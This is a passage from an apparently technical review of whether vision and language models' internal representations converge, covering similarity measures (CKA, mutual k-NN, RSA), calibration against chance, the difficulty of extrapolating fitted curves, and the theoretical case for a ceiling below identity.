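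The table does not show that the global trend is absent, since a correlation of 0.45 for linear CKA is still positive. All 204 pairs also scored above chance under both CKA and mutual k-NN, so the models share some structure by either measure. A correlation measures how consistently a score rises, not how much. A score that rose at every step from 0.10 to 0.11 would have a higher correlation than one that rose unevenly from 0.10 to 0.40.

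In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) dispute the explanation of the width effect. They argue that calculations for random numbers may not apply to trained networks, whose activations are highly structured. In their account, wider networks are more similar to one another because they have room to give each feature of an input its own direction, which reduces interference between features. Across 30 models, they found that feature directions were closer to perpendicular in wider models, while the raw representations were not.

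This objection is stronger against the random-number explanation than against calibration, because the shuffling uses the networks' real activations without assuming they are random. If width helps two networks arrange the same inputs in similar ways, shuffling destroys that similarity, so the threshold does not include it. Some of the remaining correlation of 0.45 could reflect this effect of width, though the result for unbiased CKA shows no sign of it.

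The same measure can also produce different curves at different settings. One version of CKA computes the similarity of two inputs as exp(−*D*²/2σ²), where *D* is the distance between them and σ is a bandwidth chosen by the researcher. For two inputs at distance 1, the similarity is nearly 0 at a bandwidth of 0.1, about 0.14 at 0.5 and about 0.88 at 2. A narrow bandwidth therefore restricts the comparison to very close inputs.

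At a kernel bandwidth of 0.1, Gröger and colleagues found raw scores near 1 and calibrated scores near 0. In both networks, each input was similar to almost nothing but itself, so the kernels matched automatically. At 0.5, the calibrated scores rose with model size, levelled off and dipped slightly for the largest models. At 2 and 5, they stayed above chance but rose little further. A researcher who used only 0.5 might have reported the start of a reversal.

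### Neighbours in a larger gallery

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the gallery. In a gallery this small, the nearest match for a photograph of a car may be another vehicle of almost any kind, and two networks can share that match because there is no better one. To test what happens when better matches are available, Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 pairs as queries and searched for neighbours in galleries of up to one million Wikipedia pairs and 15 million pairs from LAION, a collection of captioned web images. They removed near-duplicate images and repeated captions because these would produce easy matches.

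For DINOv2 and the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA, mutual k-NN at *k* = 10 fell from 0.135 with a gallery of 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. At *k* = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. At 0.008, the networks shared on average fewer than one neighbour in a hundred, though this is still far above the chance level of less than one in a million. When *k* was kept at one hundredth of the gallery size, the score remained stable.

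An example from Koepke and colleagues shows how the networks can find different matches that are both good. Given a photograph of a car, the vision model finds another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, whatever its pose.

To check whether a test this strict would give any two networks low scores, Koepke and colleagues compared models that receive the same kind of data. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA gave the same nearest neighbour for 59% to 62% of queries at every gallery size up to one million. Same-modality scores fell by at most a factor of two, while the cross-modal score at *k* = 1 fell by a factor of about 50.

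The decline also persisted with new layers chosen for each gallery, with other vision and language models, and with machine-written descriptions averaging 478 words in place of the Wikipedia captions. The detailed descriptions raised the scores at every gallery size but did not prevent the decline. Short captions are therefore not the main cause, though even a long description might omit details that a vision model uses to order very similar images.

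How similarity changes with capability also depends on the gallery. With *k* = 10, stronger language models are clearly more similar to DINOv2 on the original 1,024 pairs, but this trend disappears on a million pairs. It returns on the same million pairs when *k* is 10,000, or 1% of the gallery.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that the "local" agreement Gröger and colleagues found is coarse. When a neighbourhood is 1% of a small gallery, the neighbours mostly belong to the same broad category, and models can agree on categories without agreeing on finer distinctions. On this view, the local agreement that survives calibration and the global agreement that weakens both reflect the same coarse overlap.

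That account convincingly explains what ten neighbours in 1,024 can show, but not why calibration weakened the trend in CKA and left mutual k-NN unchanged, since both measures used the same small gallery. Gröger and colleagues also found that the rise was clearest at *k* = 10 and that raw scores levelled off among the larger models at *k* = 100, about 10% of the gallery.

The two studies show the clearest trend at an intermediate scale. Similarity levels off among the larger models at 10% of the gallery, rises at 1%, and shows no trend at ten in a million. As models get stronger, they might agree on broad categories first and on finer distinctions later. If so, similarity in the million-item test could begin to rise with stronger models. Alternatively, text and images might never lead to the same fine ordering, so the score at that scale would stay low. The existing measurements cover too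 narrow a range of models to decide between these possibilities.

The ratio of images to captions also affects mutual k-NN. Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with several computer-generated images for each caption and added the images gradually. The score at *k* = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012, although the models were unchanged, because an image's nearest neighbours were increasingly other images for the same caption, while the caption's nearest neighbours described something else. CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66, and RSA between 0.56 and 0.59. Mutual k-NN is less sensitive than CKA to the width of the networks but much more sensitive to the make-up of the set of images and captions being compared.

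### Which inputs are close and how close they are

Unlike CKA, mutual k-NN compares only small neighbourhoods and ignores numerical distances. You et al. separated the effects of these two differences using the same 204 model pairs and 1,024 images.

A measure built from minimum spanning trees covers the whole collection of inputs but ignores distances. Each network's tree connects all the inputs using the smallest possible total length of links, like the shortest road network that joins every town in a region. With 1,024 inputs, each tree has 1,023 links. The score is the share of links that appear in both networks' trees, regardless of their lengths.

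After calibration, the minimum spanning tree score generally rose with model size, as mutual k-NN did, and the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs. You et al. conclude that convergence in the relations between inputs extends beyond local neighbourhoods. The result is less decisive than it looks, because many links in a minimum spanning tree join inputs that are close together, and two measures that both depend heavily on close pairs would be expected to agree.

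You and colleagues then added a requirement about distance. When two networks agree that a pair of inputs is linked, the pair counts in proportion to how well they agree on its length:

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\ln D_A-\ln D_B|}{\tau}\right)$$

Here *D*_A and *D*_B are the distances in the two networks, rescaled so that both networks have the same typical distance. A smaller tolerance τ makes the test stricter. If one distance is 10% longer than the other, the pair has a weight of 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and less than 0.0001 at τ = 0.01.

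The table gives the results for mutual k-NN. The last two columns are average rank correlations between model size and similarity within model families.

| Tolerance τ | Share of the original score left | Correlation with language-model size | Correlation with vision-model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distance requirement | 100% | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 86% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 39% | 0.38 | 0.71 |
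| 0.01 | 6% | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| 0.001 | 0.7% | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.29 | 0.36 |

The scores had to fall because a stricter test gives every imperfect match less weight, but the correlations with model size depend only on the order of the scores and could have stayed the same. Their decline means that larger models were less consistently the more similar ones. With spanning trees, the correlation with language-model size fell from 0.77 without a distance requirement to 0.13 at the strictest setting, and the correlation with vision-model size fell from 0.89 to −0.17. You et al. do not interpret the negative value as evidence that larger models become less similar.

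At the strictest settings, so little of the score remains that random variation could hide a real trend. The result at τ = 0.1 is more informative because over a third of the score remains, yet the correlation with language-model size has already fallen by more than half. The correlation with vision-model size is almost unchanged, so the flattening begins much earlier for language models than for vision models.

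RSA provides another check because it covers all pairs of inputs but, in the version used here, compares only the order of their distances. Gröger and colleagues found that its chance level stays near zero at any width. For the 19 older language models, Koepke and colleagues fitted calibrated RSA against HellaSwag and Wikitext and obtained R² values of 0.60 and 0.69 (correlations of about 0.78 and 0.83). Calibrated CKA gave only 0.21 and 0.32. A global measure can therefore keep a strong trend among older models after calibration. This suggests that whether a measure uses the order of distances or their numerical values matters more than whether it is local or global.

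Bangachev and colleagues offer a model of how different networks could give an input the same neighbours but at different distances. In their model, each input has a few attributes, and a network represents the input as a weighted sum of attribute vectors, plus some error. A cat might have the attributes "animal", "furry" and "pet". If the attribute vectors are nearly perpendicular and the errors are small, the similarity of two inputs depends mainly on the attributes they share. All good networks will then place a cat closer to a dog than to a truck. But one network may give more weight to "animal" and another to "pet", so the distance between the cat and the dog can differ from one network to the other.

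The same model would explain the gallery experiment. In a gallery of millions, many inputs share the cat's main attributes, and the weights determine which of them are nearest, so networks with different weights would have different nearest neighbours. If the model is right, better training could bring agreement on coarse neighbourhoods close to its maximum while agreement on distances stayed well below 1.

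Bangachev and colleagues also found that subtracting each network's average vector and rescaling all vectors to the same length consistently increased the measured similarity between models. The height of a curve can therefore depend on how the activations are prepared.

### A level and a trend

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 language models, from GPT-2 variants to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They found much stronger agreement on the overall arrangement of sentences than within small neighbourhoods, which seems to contradict the finding that neighbourhood agreement is more robust.

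Neighbourhood-weighted RSA is a modified form of RSA. Like ordinary RSA, it ranks the distances between all pairs of sentences in each network, but it then calculates the correlation using only pairs that are close in at least one network. Enlarging the neighbourhoods adds more pairs until the result equals ordinary RSA. This puts local and global agreement on the same scale, whereas mutual k-NN and CKA scores are on different scales.

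On web text, agreement over all pairs was about 0.53. It was about 0.10 in the smallest neighbourhoods, which contained 0.5% of the sentences, and about 0.31 in neighbourhoods that contained 20%.

These figures show the level of agreement in one set of models, while Gröger and colleagues describe how agreement changes with capability. For example, weak models could score 0.53 over all pairs and 0.05 in small neighbourhoods, while strong models score 0.53 and 0.15. Global agreement would be higher than local agreement in both groups, but only local agreement would rise with capability. Wu and Khosla make the same distinction and do not claim that global agreement grows faster with capability.

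The two studies also define local agreement differently. Mutual k-NN measures whether two networks have the same nearest neighbours. Neighbourhood-weighted RSA tests whether they rank the distances between nearby pairs in the same order, which is harder because those distances differ so little. It also includes every pair that is close in one network but far apart in the other, and these mismatches lower the correlation. Part of the gap between 0.53 and 0.10 therefore comes from how the score selects pairs. The gap is not inevitable, however, since Wu and Khosla constructed an artificial case in which local agreement was perfect and global agreement was only 0.14.

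The choice of sentences also affects the measured similarity. In a separate experiment, Wu and Khosla found an RSA of 0.48 on varied sentences but only 0.33 on sentences with the same grammatical form. In another, RSA was 0.31 on lists of invented words with no meaning or sentence structure. Some of the similarity between language models must therefore come from something other than a shared picture of the world, such as how they process spelling.

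### What holds under every measure

There is good evidence that vision and language models agree more than expected by chance. Mutual k-NN, spanning trees and the usual forms of CKA all show this agreement. Most pairs of models do not exceed chance under CKA with a very narrow bandwidth, or under the spanning-tree score at the strictest distance setting, where only 82 of the 204 pairs did. The evidence that agreement rises with capability is weaker. Among older models, the rise is strong for scores based on neighbours or on the order of distances, but weak or absent for scores based on numerical distances. The rise also disappears for small neighbourhoods in a large gallery.

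The levelling-off among newer models depends less on the measure. In the trend check by Koepke and colleagues, it appeared under calibrated RSA and CKA as well as under mutual k-NN. The CKA result adds little because the older models showed barely any CKA trend that could level off, but they did show a clear RSA trend. All three tests used the short Wikipedia captions, so the captions could still be the cause even though the measures agree.

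No measure gives good evidence that convergence reverses in stronger models. The closest results are the slight dip in CKA at a single bandwidth and the correlation of −0.17 at the strictest distance setting, and neither appears at neighbouring settings. There is also no good evidence that the representations of vision and language models approach identity. Gröger and colleagues obtained raw scores near 1 with a narrow bandwidth, but these fell to about 0 after calibration.

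Future curves could rise or fall because of the test rather than the models. If networks keep getting wider while researchers keep using 1,024 inputs, uncalibrated CKA will drift towards 1 even if the networks' real similarity stays the same. If researchers use larger galleries as models improve but keep *k* at 10, mutual k-NN will fall. A rise or fall in much stronger systems will be informative only if the number of inputs, the relative size of the neighbourhoods and the correction for chance are the same as for the older models.

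## Which curves fit the record

Most published trend lines for similarity are straight. A straight line is easy to fit and gives a clear prediction, but curves that level off, speed up or turn down would fit the older models about as well. All of these fits differ noticeably only well beyond the observed range, so only models that far out would show how the rise ends.

### Four curves through the same two scores

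An invented example shows how little the curves differ within the data. The weakest model tested has capability *x* = 0 and a similarity of 0.08, and the strongest has *x* = 4 and a similarity of 0.16. All four curves below pass through both points.

| Curve | Formula | *x* = 2 | *x* = 8 | *x* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.08 + 0.02*x* | 0.120 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Exponential approach to 0.30 | 0.30 − 0.22e^(−0.113*x*) | 0.125 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
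| Logistic curve with limit 1 | 1/(1 + e^(2.442 − 0.196*x*)) | 0.114 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Parabola with its peak at *x* = 8 | 0.187 − (*x* − 8)²/600 | 0.127 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

The exponential curve closes about 11% of the remaining distance to 0.30 with each unit of capability. The logistic curve is S-shaped, so its growth speeds up until it reaches half its limit, just past *x* = 12, and then slows down. At *x* = 12, the curves' predictions range from 0.16, for one that is already falling, to 0.48, for one rising toward identity. At *x* = 2, in the middle of the data, they differ by at most 0.013.

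Real models scatter around a trend line by roughly 0.01 to 0.02 in similarity score. Koepke and colleagues fitted straight lines to the older language models, and the best fit left a quarter of the variance unexplained while the worst left two thirds. If the scores were spread evenly between 0.08 and 0.16, their standard deviation would be about 0.023, and a typical model would miss its line by about 0.012 in the best case and 0.019 in the worst.

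Most of the scatter in the published plots probably comes from differences between models, so larger image sets would not remove much of it. Herbst and colleagues drew three random samples of 1,024 captioned images and used each to score models trained on images and text together. The scores had standard deviations of only 0.001 to 0.006 across samples.

Telling the curves apart would take many more models. Suppose the scatter is 0.012 and a researcher tests equal numbers of independent models at *x* = 0, 2 and 4. Separating the straight line from the logistic curve by two standard errors would take about 24 models at each level, and separating the exponential curve from the parabola would take about 185.

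Scores must lie between 0 and 1, so neither curve can fit indefinitely. The straight line reaches 1 at *x* = 46, and the parabola falls below 0 shortly before *x* = 19. Either curve could stop fitting before its limit, but these limits don't establish where. The line, for example, could stop fitting at *x* = 5 or at *x* = 40.

At *x* = 5, the four curves give values between 0.17 and 0.19, but the stronger recent models have stayed near 0.15 on the Wikipedia captions. If those models do lie further along the capability axis, none of the four curves fits as drawn. An exponential curve with a limit near 0.16 would fit, as would a parabola that peaks near the end of the older data. The straight line and the logistic curve remain possible only if the captions or the choice of benchmark caused the flattening.

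### Why a limit is hard to find before the curve bends

The limit of 0.30 in the example was arbitrary. Exponential curves with very different limits pass through the same two points.

| Limit | *x* = 2 | *x* = 8 | *x* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.131 | 0.187 | 0.196 |
| 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.211 | 0.243 |
| 0.50 | 0.122 | 0.225 | 0.277 |
| 1.00 | 0.121 | 0.233 | 0.300 |

Raising the limit from 0.50 to 1 changes the value by about 0.001 in the middle of the data and by only 0.023 at *x* = 12, three times the tested range.

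The algebra shows why. Write *L* for the limit, *s*₀ for the similarity at *x* = 0 and *c* for the rate of approach. For small values of *cx*,

$$s(x)=L-(L-s_0)e^{-cx}\approx s_0+(L-s_0)c\,x-\tfrac{1}{2}(L-s_0)c^2x^2$$

The initial slope is (*L* − *s*₀)*c*. Doubling the distance to the limit and halving the rate leaves this slope unchanged. The two cases differ only in the squared term, which describes the bend. Scores that show no clear bend therefore determine the slope well but barely constrain the limit.

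*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) examines the same problem for S-shaped curves. It constructs curves with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 that grow identically until each reaches half its own limit. Before that point, even infinitely many perfect measurements could not show which curve produced them. Three perfect measurements would determine an ordinary logistic curve, but real measurements contain noise.

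A simulation tested the effect of noise on estimates of a logistic curve's limit, using a curve with a true limit of 1. It used five measurements from before the inflection point, where growth begins to slow, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Over 500 repetitions, the estimated limit averaged 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.14. When the true growth rate was supplied, the average was 1.04 and the standard deviation 0.19.

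Those averages are more accurate than a forecaster could usually expect. The method started from the assumption that all limits between 0 and 2 were equally likely, and the middle of that range is 1, the correct answer, so the estimates would tend to stay near 1 even if the data held little information. Sandberg and colleagues also caution that a single data set gives a far more uncertain estimate than the average of 500.

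Early logistic fits tend to put the limit at about twice the current level and the inflection point close to the present. For a similarity record that ends at 0.16, such a fit would tend to give a limit of about 0.32 even if the true limit were much higher. If refitting the curve without the strongest models lowers the estimated limit, the estimate probably reflects where the record ends rather than a real ceiling.

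Studies of biological growth have had the same difficulty. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) concludes that early data cannot determine the maximum size in a logistic growth model, and tests this with 22 observations from the first five days. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) finds that early and middle data could in principle determine the largest population an environment can support, but with an extremely wide confidence region.

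Forecasts of AI capability are a recent example. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, defined as the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes half the time. An exponential curve fitted METR's data for leading models since 2019 with an R² of 0.98. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to 15 of these models and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025. The paper concluded that the data alone could not rule out either curve.

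Their logistic curve had a much smaller average squared error than the exponential, 27 against 340. But they had fitted it to minimise that error, while METR had fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives short horizons more weight. The newest model in the data was from November 2025. A logistic curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection point, but by late 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, far beyond double the mid-2025 level. The early inflection point therefore probably resulted from where the data ended, as Sandberg and colleagues would expect.

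Turning points are also hard to forecast. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted an epidemic model to Spanish COVID-19 cases up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks into a lockdown. The growth in cases was already slowing, but the fit gave only a 26% chance that active cases would peak as a result of the lockdown. Its 95% range included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. Spain closed non-essential businesses on 30 March, and cases peaked around 18 April. The tighter measures may have helped bring about the peak, so the forecast was not necessarily wrong.

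Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise with complete, error-free data from a simulated epidemic and still found a wide range of possible futures. In their model, growth in cases slows both before the epidemic shrinks and before it settles into a slower exponential rise. Slowing growth in similarity scores is ambiguous in the same way, because the scores may then level off, fall or, as in a broken power law, continue with a different slope. Small errors should multiply less quickly than in an epidemic, though, because similarity scores do not grow exponentially.

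### The choice of horizontal axis

Capability has no natural unit. Researchers have plotted similarity against the number of parameters, training computation, loss (the error in predicting text) and benchmark accuracy. The same scores can form a different curve on each axis.

Some properties do not depend on the scale. Suppose a researcher replaces *x* with *u* = *g*(*x*), where *g* always increases. A rising curve still rises, a peak is still a peak, and the limit as capability grows is unchanged. Straightness and curvature can change, because the new slope is the old slope divided by the rate at which *g* stretches the axis:

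$$\frac{ds}{du}=\frac{ds/dx}{g'(x)}$$

For example, suppose each increase of 1 in *x* multiplies the computation required by ten. If a model at *x* = 0 takes 1 unit of computation, the straight line's first gain of 0.02 takes 9 more units and its fourth takes 9,000 more. Plotted against computation, the line flattens sharply, although it has no upper limit. Computation is usually plotted on a logarithmic axis, which would make the line straight again.

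Conversely, similarity that levels off can appear as a straight line when the horizontal axis is bounded, as benchmark accuracy is at 100%. Plotted against *u* = 1 − e^(−0.113*x*), the exponential curve becomes the straight line *s* = 0.08 + 0.22*u*. Because *u* cannot exceed 1, the line ends at a similarity of 0.30, far below the value for identical representations.

This matters for the original evidence, because Huh and colleagues found a straight line against the language-modelling score, which falls as the loss rises and cannot exceed 1. Text is partly unpredictable, so even an ideal model would score below 1. Scaling laws commonly describe the loss as *E* + *AC*^(−α), where *C* is computation and *E* is the part that no amount of computation removes. If similarity equals *a* − *b* × loss, then

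$$s=(a-bE)-bA\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Similarity would then level off at *a* − *bE* as computation grows. As an invented example, suppose similarity is 0.08 at a language-modelling score of 0.3 and 0.16 at a score of 0.5. The straight line through these points gives a similarity of only 0.36 at a score of 1, which no model can reach. So even if the original trend continued perfectly, representations need not become identical. Similarity could rise further if models kept improving in ways that this score does not capture.

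Each of the usual axes has its own weaknesses.

| Axis | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Developers of open-weight models publish the number, and it has no upper limit | Leaves out training data and methods, and usually rises with the width of the network |
| Training computation | Reflects both model size and the amount of data | Leaves out improvements in method, and developers often do not publish it |
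| Loss | Can separate models with small differences in skill | Has a floor, depends on the text used, and can miss skills gained in later training |
| Benchmark accuracy | Measures what a model can do | Cannot exceed 100%, and different subjects rank models differently |

Changing the benchmark can reorder the models as well as stretch the axis. Suppose a knowledge test ranks four models, and their similarity scores, from weakest model to strongest, are 0.13, 0.14, 0.15 and 0.16. Similarity then rises steadily with knowledge. If a mathematics test ranks the same models so that the order of their similarity scores is 0.15, 0.13, 0.16 and 0.14, the correlation between rank and similarity is zero.

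Something like this seems to happen with real models. When Koepke and colleagues checked the trend, the same newer models followed the old line for some benchmarks but not for others. A claim that similarity has levelled off is therefore incomplete unless it names the capability that kept rising.

The estimated limit can also depend on what the researcher increases. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf estimated how similar vision models could become to the primate brain. Enlarging the models while using all the available training images gave a limit of 0.44. Adding images gave 0.46 with one image collection and 0.48 with another. These limits can differ even though rescaling preserves a limit, because enlarging the models and adding images are different changes, and whichever factor stays fixed can limit similarity.

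Ge and colleagues explain that METR introduced its time horizon because accuracy is bounded and so cannot show whether growth is exponential. The time horizon could also distinguish strong models that score nearly full marks on older tests. However, its tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a rise in the horizon might have little to do with how a model represents photographs.

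### Models that are not independent

The 55 language models that Koepke and colleagues tested come from 13 families, so they may provide less evidence than 55 unrelated models would. Models in one family usually share an architecture, a training method and much of their training data, so if one lies above the trend line, the others probably do too. The families also overlap. For example, the distilled DeepSeek-R1 models are Qwen and Llama models with further training.

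A standard formula gives a rough estimate of the lost information. If each family has *m* models and their deviations from the trend have a correlation of ρ, then *n* models provide about as much information about an average as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. For 55 models in 13 families, with an assumed correlation of 0.5, the equivalent is about 21 independent models. The effect on a fitted curve depends on how the families are spread along the capability axis, but 55 related models clearly cannot replace the 72 or more independent ones in the earlier calculation.

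The original evidence covers a narrower range of models. Of the 78 vision models that Huh and colleagues compared, 49 were ResNet-18 networks, a small and fairly old design, all trained with the same kind of objective on different image collections, many of them synthetic. Weak models may therefore have differed from one another partly because they learned from unusual and dissimilar images. The language models in the main cross-modal graph came from three families: BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA.

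Comparing models in pairs also makes the sample look larger than it is. Each vision model appears in 12 of the 204 pairs that Gröger and colleagues studied, so one with an unusual representation affects all 12. Similarly, a plot that compares every language model with DINOv2 may show a trend specific to DINOv2 rather than one that holds for vision models in general.

Larger models are not only more capable but also wider and deeper, and they have often trained on more data with newer methods. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a study that compared trained language models with untrained ones of the same architecture and dimensions. After the researchers removed the part of the models' match to the brain that dimensions alone could explain, the benefit of scale shrank or even reversed. Similarity between models could behave differently, but the study shows that a curve that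 rises with model size can have little to do with what the models learned.

Similarity could also rise without any gain in capability if recent models share more of their training data than older ones did. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of web pages, and many vision models learn from images from the web. If capability and data overlap both increase over time, a plot of similarity against capability cannot separate their effects.

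### A test that would separate the curves

Testing models over a wider range of capability would help far more than testing extra models within the present range. Suppose the researcher in the example tests equal numbers of models at *x* = 0, 4 and 8 instead of 0, 2 and 4. With the same scatter, the researcher would need about six models at each level to distinguish the exponential approach to 0.30 from the parabola, compared with 185 before.

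A reversal would still be hard to identify. The exponential curve with a limit of 0.20 and the parabola both give 0.187 at *x* = 8, so no number of models at those three levels could distinguish them. At *x* = 12, the exponential gives 0.196 and the parabola gives 0.160. To establish a reversal, researchers need models beyond the peak, and enough of them from different families to rule out a few unusual models as the cause of the decline.

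The study by Gokce and Schrimpf shows how to deal with some of the other problems. They trained more than 600 vision models under controlled conditions, varying the architecture, network size and number of training images separately. For several sizes of training set, they repeated the training from three random starts. They estimated the limit of each curve from the data and refitted the curve to 1,000 random resamples of the results to estimate its uncertainty.

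Across 600 controlled models, the fitted curve for similarity to brain activity is 0.48 − 0.55*C*^(−0.16), where *C* is training computation in rescaled units. The remaining distance to the limit of 0.48 halves each time computation increases about 76-fold. The curve for similarity to behaviour is 1 − 1.4*C*^(−0.06), and halving the distance to its limit of 1 takes about 100,000 times as much computation. The limit for behaviour therefore depends on a much longer extrapolation than the limit for brain activity, and it remains uncertain even with this many models.

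A comparable test of similarity between language and vision models would include several model families, each trained at several sizes and on several amounts of data, with repeated runs. Some families should be trained on separate data, to show how much of the similarity comes from shared sources. Both the language and the vision models should improve, because a fixed vision model could itself limit the similarity. The images, detailed captions and scoring method should stay the same throughout.

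The researchers would then fit all four kinds of curve to the weaker models and publish the predictions before measuring the stronger ones. They should also choose the capability measure in advance, since a later choice could turn a plateau into a rise. To estimate uncertainty, they should resample whole families instead of single models. The best curve would be the one that predicted the stronger models most accurately, including those from families left out of the fit.

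Training such a series up to the level of today's strongest systems would be extremely expensive. A cheaper approach would use small controlled models to measure the effects of width, data and family, then add existing models to extend the range. Developers of closed models could compute similarity scores on the shared images and captions and publish them without releasing the models. In the example, a few scores near *x* = 8 would distinguish a logistic curve at 0.29 from a straight line at 0.24, but distinguishing a low limit from a reversal would require models near *x* = 12.

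## Whether similarity has a ceiling below identity

Fitting a curve to the scores of today's models cannot determine the limit those scores are approaching. Theory can specify when two networks would have to become identical, and pairs that ought to agree closely show how high scores go in practice. Similarity between vision and language models probably has a ceiling below identity, because captions leave out information and the models also seem to arrange the information they share differently. The case for a ceiling is weaker for two networks that receive the same data.

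### What a score of 0.16 means

The highest similarity score Huh and colleagues found between language and vision models was 0.16. They asked whether this score indicates strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with large differences left to explain, but did not settle the question.

Herbst and colleagues later scored other pairs for reference on the same 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions, again with ten neighbours. CLIP, SigLIP 2 and Qwen3-VL-Embedding all learned from images paired with text, so each score compares the system's image side with its own text side.

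| Pair | Mutual k-NN |
|---|---|
| Two unrelated networks (chance level) | about 0.01 |
| SigLIP 2, images and text | 0.08 |
| DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B, trained separately | 0.14 |
| CLIP, images and text | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding, images and text | 0.22 |
| Two language models | about 0.5 |
| Two vision models | 0.54 |

Even two vision models given the same photographs share only about 54% of their neighbours, so 1 is an unrealistic standard for this test. A score of 0.16 is about 30% of the level for two vision models and about 73% of the level for Qwen3-VL-Embedding, the best of the three systems that learned to match images with text.

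The Wikipedia captions account for part of the low score. Separately trained models scored just above 0.3 on COCO and DOCCI, two collections with more informative captions written by people. Those pairs included text embedding models, which are language models trained further to place texts of similar meaning close together, so the choice of model may also have raised the scores. Scores vary by less than 0.01 between random samples of images, so noise cannot explain the remaining distance to 0.5. A score of 0.16 therefore reflects poor captions and a strict test as well as real differences between the models. As Bangachev and colleagues point out, similarity depends on the inputs used to measure it as well as on the models, so any ceiling applies to a particular set of images and captions.

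### The argument for identity

The case for a limit of exactly 1 rests on a derivation by Huh and colleagues for an idealised world made up of a sequence of discrete events. A camera or a written description turns each event into an observation. The derivation assumes that observations are bijective, meaning that different events produce different observations, so no information is lost.

The networks in this world are contrastive learners. They receive pairs of observations, some from events that occurred close together and others picked independently, and learn to tell the two kinds of pair apart.

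1. The best possible judgement about observations *a* and *b* depends on how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. This ratio is P(*a*, *b*)/(P(*a*)P(*b*)), where P(*a*, *b*) is the frequency of the pair among nearby events, and P(*a*) and P(*b*) are the frequencies of the two observations.
2. The network expresses its judgement as the inner product of the two representations. With ideal training, this equals the logarithm of the ratio, known as the pointwise mutual information, plus a constant *c*:

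$$\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle=\ln\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c$$

3. Bijective observations only rename the events, so the frequencies are the same for events, images and texts.
4. A network trained on images and one trained on text therefore arrive at the same kernel, apart from the constant.

For example, suppose yellow cars make up 10% of events and airports 5%. If they appeared together only by chance, 0.5% of nearby pairs would consist of a yellow car and an airport. If the actual share is 2%, the ratio is 4 and the pointwise mutual information is ln 4, or about 1.39. Both networks would learn this value, one from pictures and the other from words.

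The derivation also assumes unlimited data, perfect training and a kernel that inner products can express. Inner products can't express every table of numbers. Huh and colleagues prove that they can express the kernel if the world is sufficiently smooth, but their condition is strict. It requires, for instance, that no two different events occur together more often than chance, which rules out the yellow car and the airport. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the conclusion may also hold in worlds that don't meet it.

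Ordinary language models learn to predict the next word, rather than learning contrastively. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that predictive training also captures which things occur together. In a small test, they calculated how often pixel colours appear near each other in photographs and compared the resulting arrangement of colours with the arrangement of colour words in two language models. Both the photograph and language-model arrangements roughly matched how people perceive differences between colours.

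Later proofs of perfect agreement also need special conditions. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) solves a mathematical model in which networks can agree perfectly, but most of the solutions with the lowest possible loss don't produce perfect agreement, so the result depends on which solution training finds. Under a more recent theorem, networks that learn by predicting the representation of one view of a scene from another agree up to a rotation, provided that no two scenes look the same and that the best solution is unique apart from rotation. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) argues that this theorem is vacuous when both views show the same state of the world, and that the experiments it was meant to explain do not meet its assumptions.

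### How lost information creates a cap

The derivation does not hold when different events can produce the same observation. Suppose red cars also make up 10% of events but occur near airports only half as often as chance predicts, so their pointwise mutual information with airports is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. A vision model can learn separate values for yellow and red cars. If both appear in captions only as "a car", a language model can learn just one value. The ratio for all cars is the average of 4 and 0.5, or 2.25, which gives a pointwise mutual information of 0.81. More captions of the same kind would make this estimate more precise but would not recover the separate values of 1.39 and −0.69.

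Huh and colleagues recognise this limitation, noting that language may be unable to convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse and that it is hard to draw a picture that means "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that models will reach the same representation only if their inputs carry enough information and the models have enough capacity. Otherwise, similarity will stop at a cap that depends on each model's capacity and on the mutual information between the inputs (how much one input reveals about the other). They did not know whether this cap would matter in practice. In a preliminary test, they had a language model summarise detailed image descriptions to various lengths, and the longer summaries gave higher similarity.

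They give no formula for the cap, but a toy model shows how one can arise. Suppose each entry in a vision model's kernel is the sum of three unrelated parts. One part is shared with language models, one is private to vision models, and one is an error that shrinks as the model improves. A language model's kernel has the same shared part but its own private part and error. If the shared part has a variance of 1, each private part a variance of 1/3 and each error a variance of *e*, the correlation between the two kernels is

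$$r_{\text{cross}}=\frac{1}{1+\tfrac13+e}$$

Two vision models also have the private part in common, so their correlation is

$$r_{\text{same}}=\frac{1+\tfrac13}{1+\tfrac13+e}$$

| Error variance | Vision and language | Two vision models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
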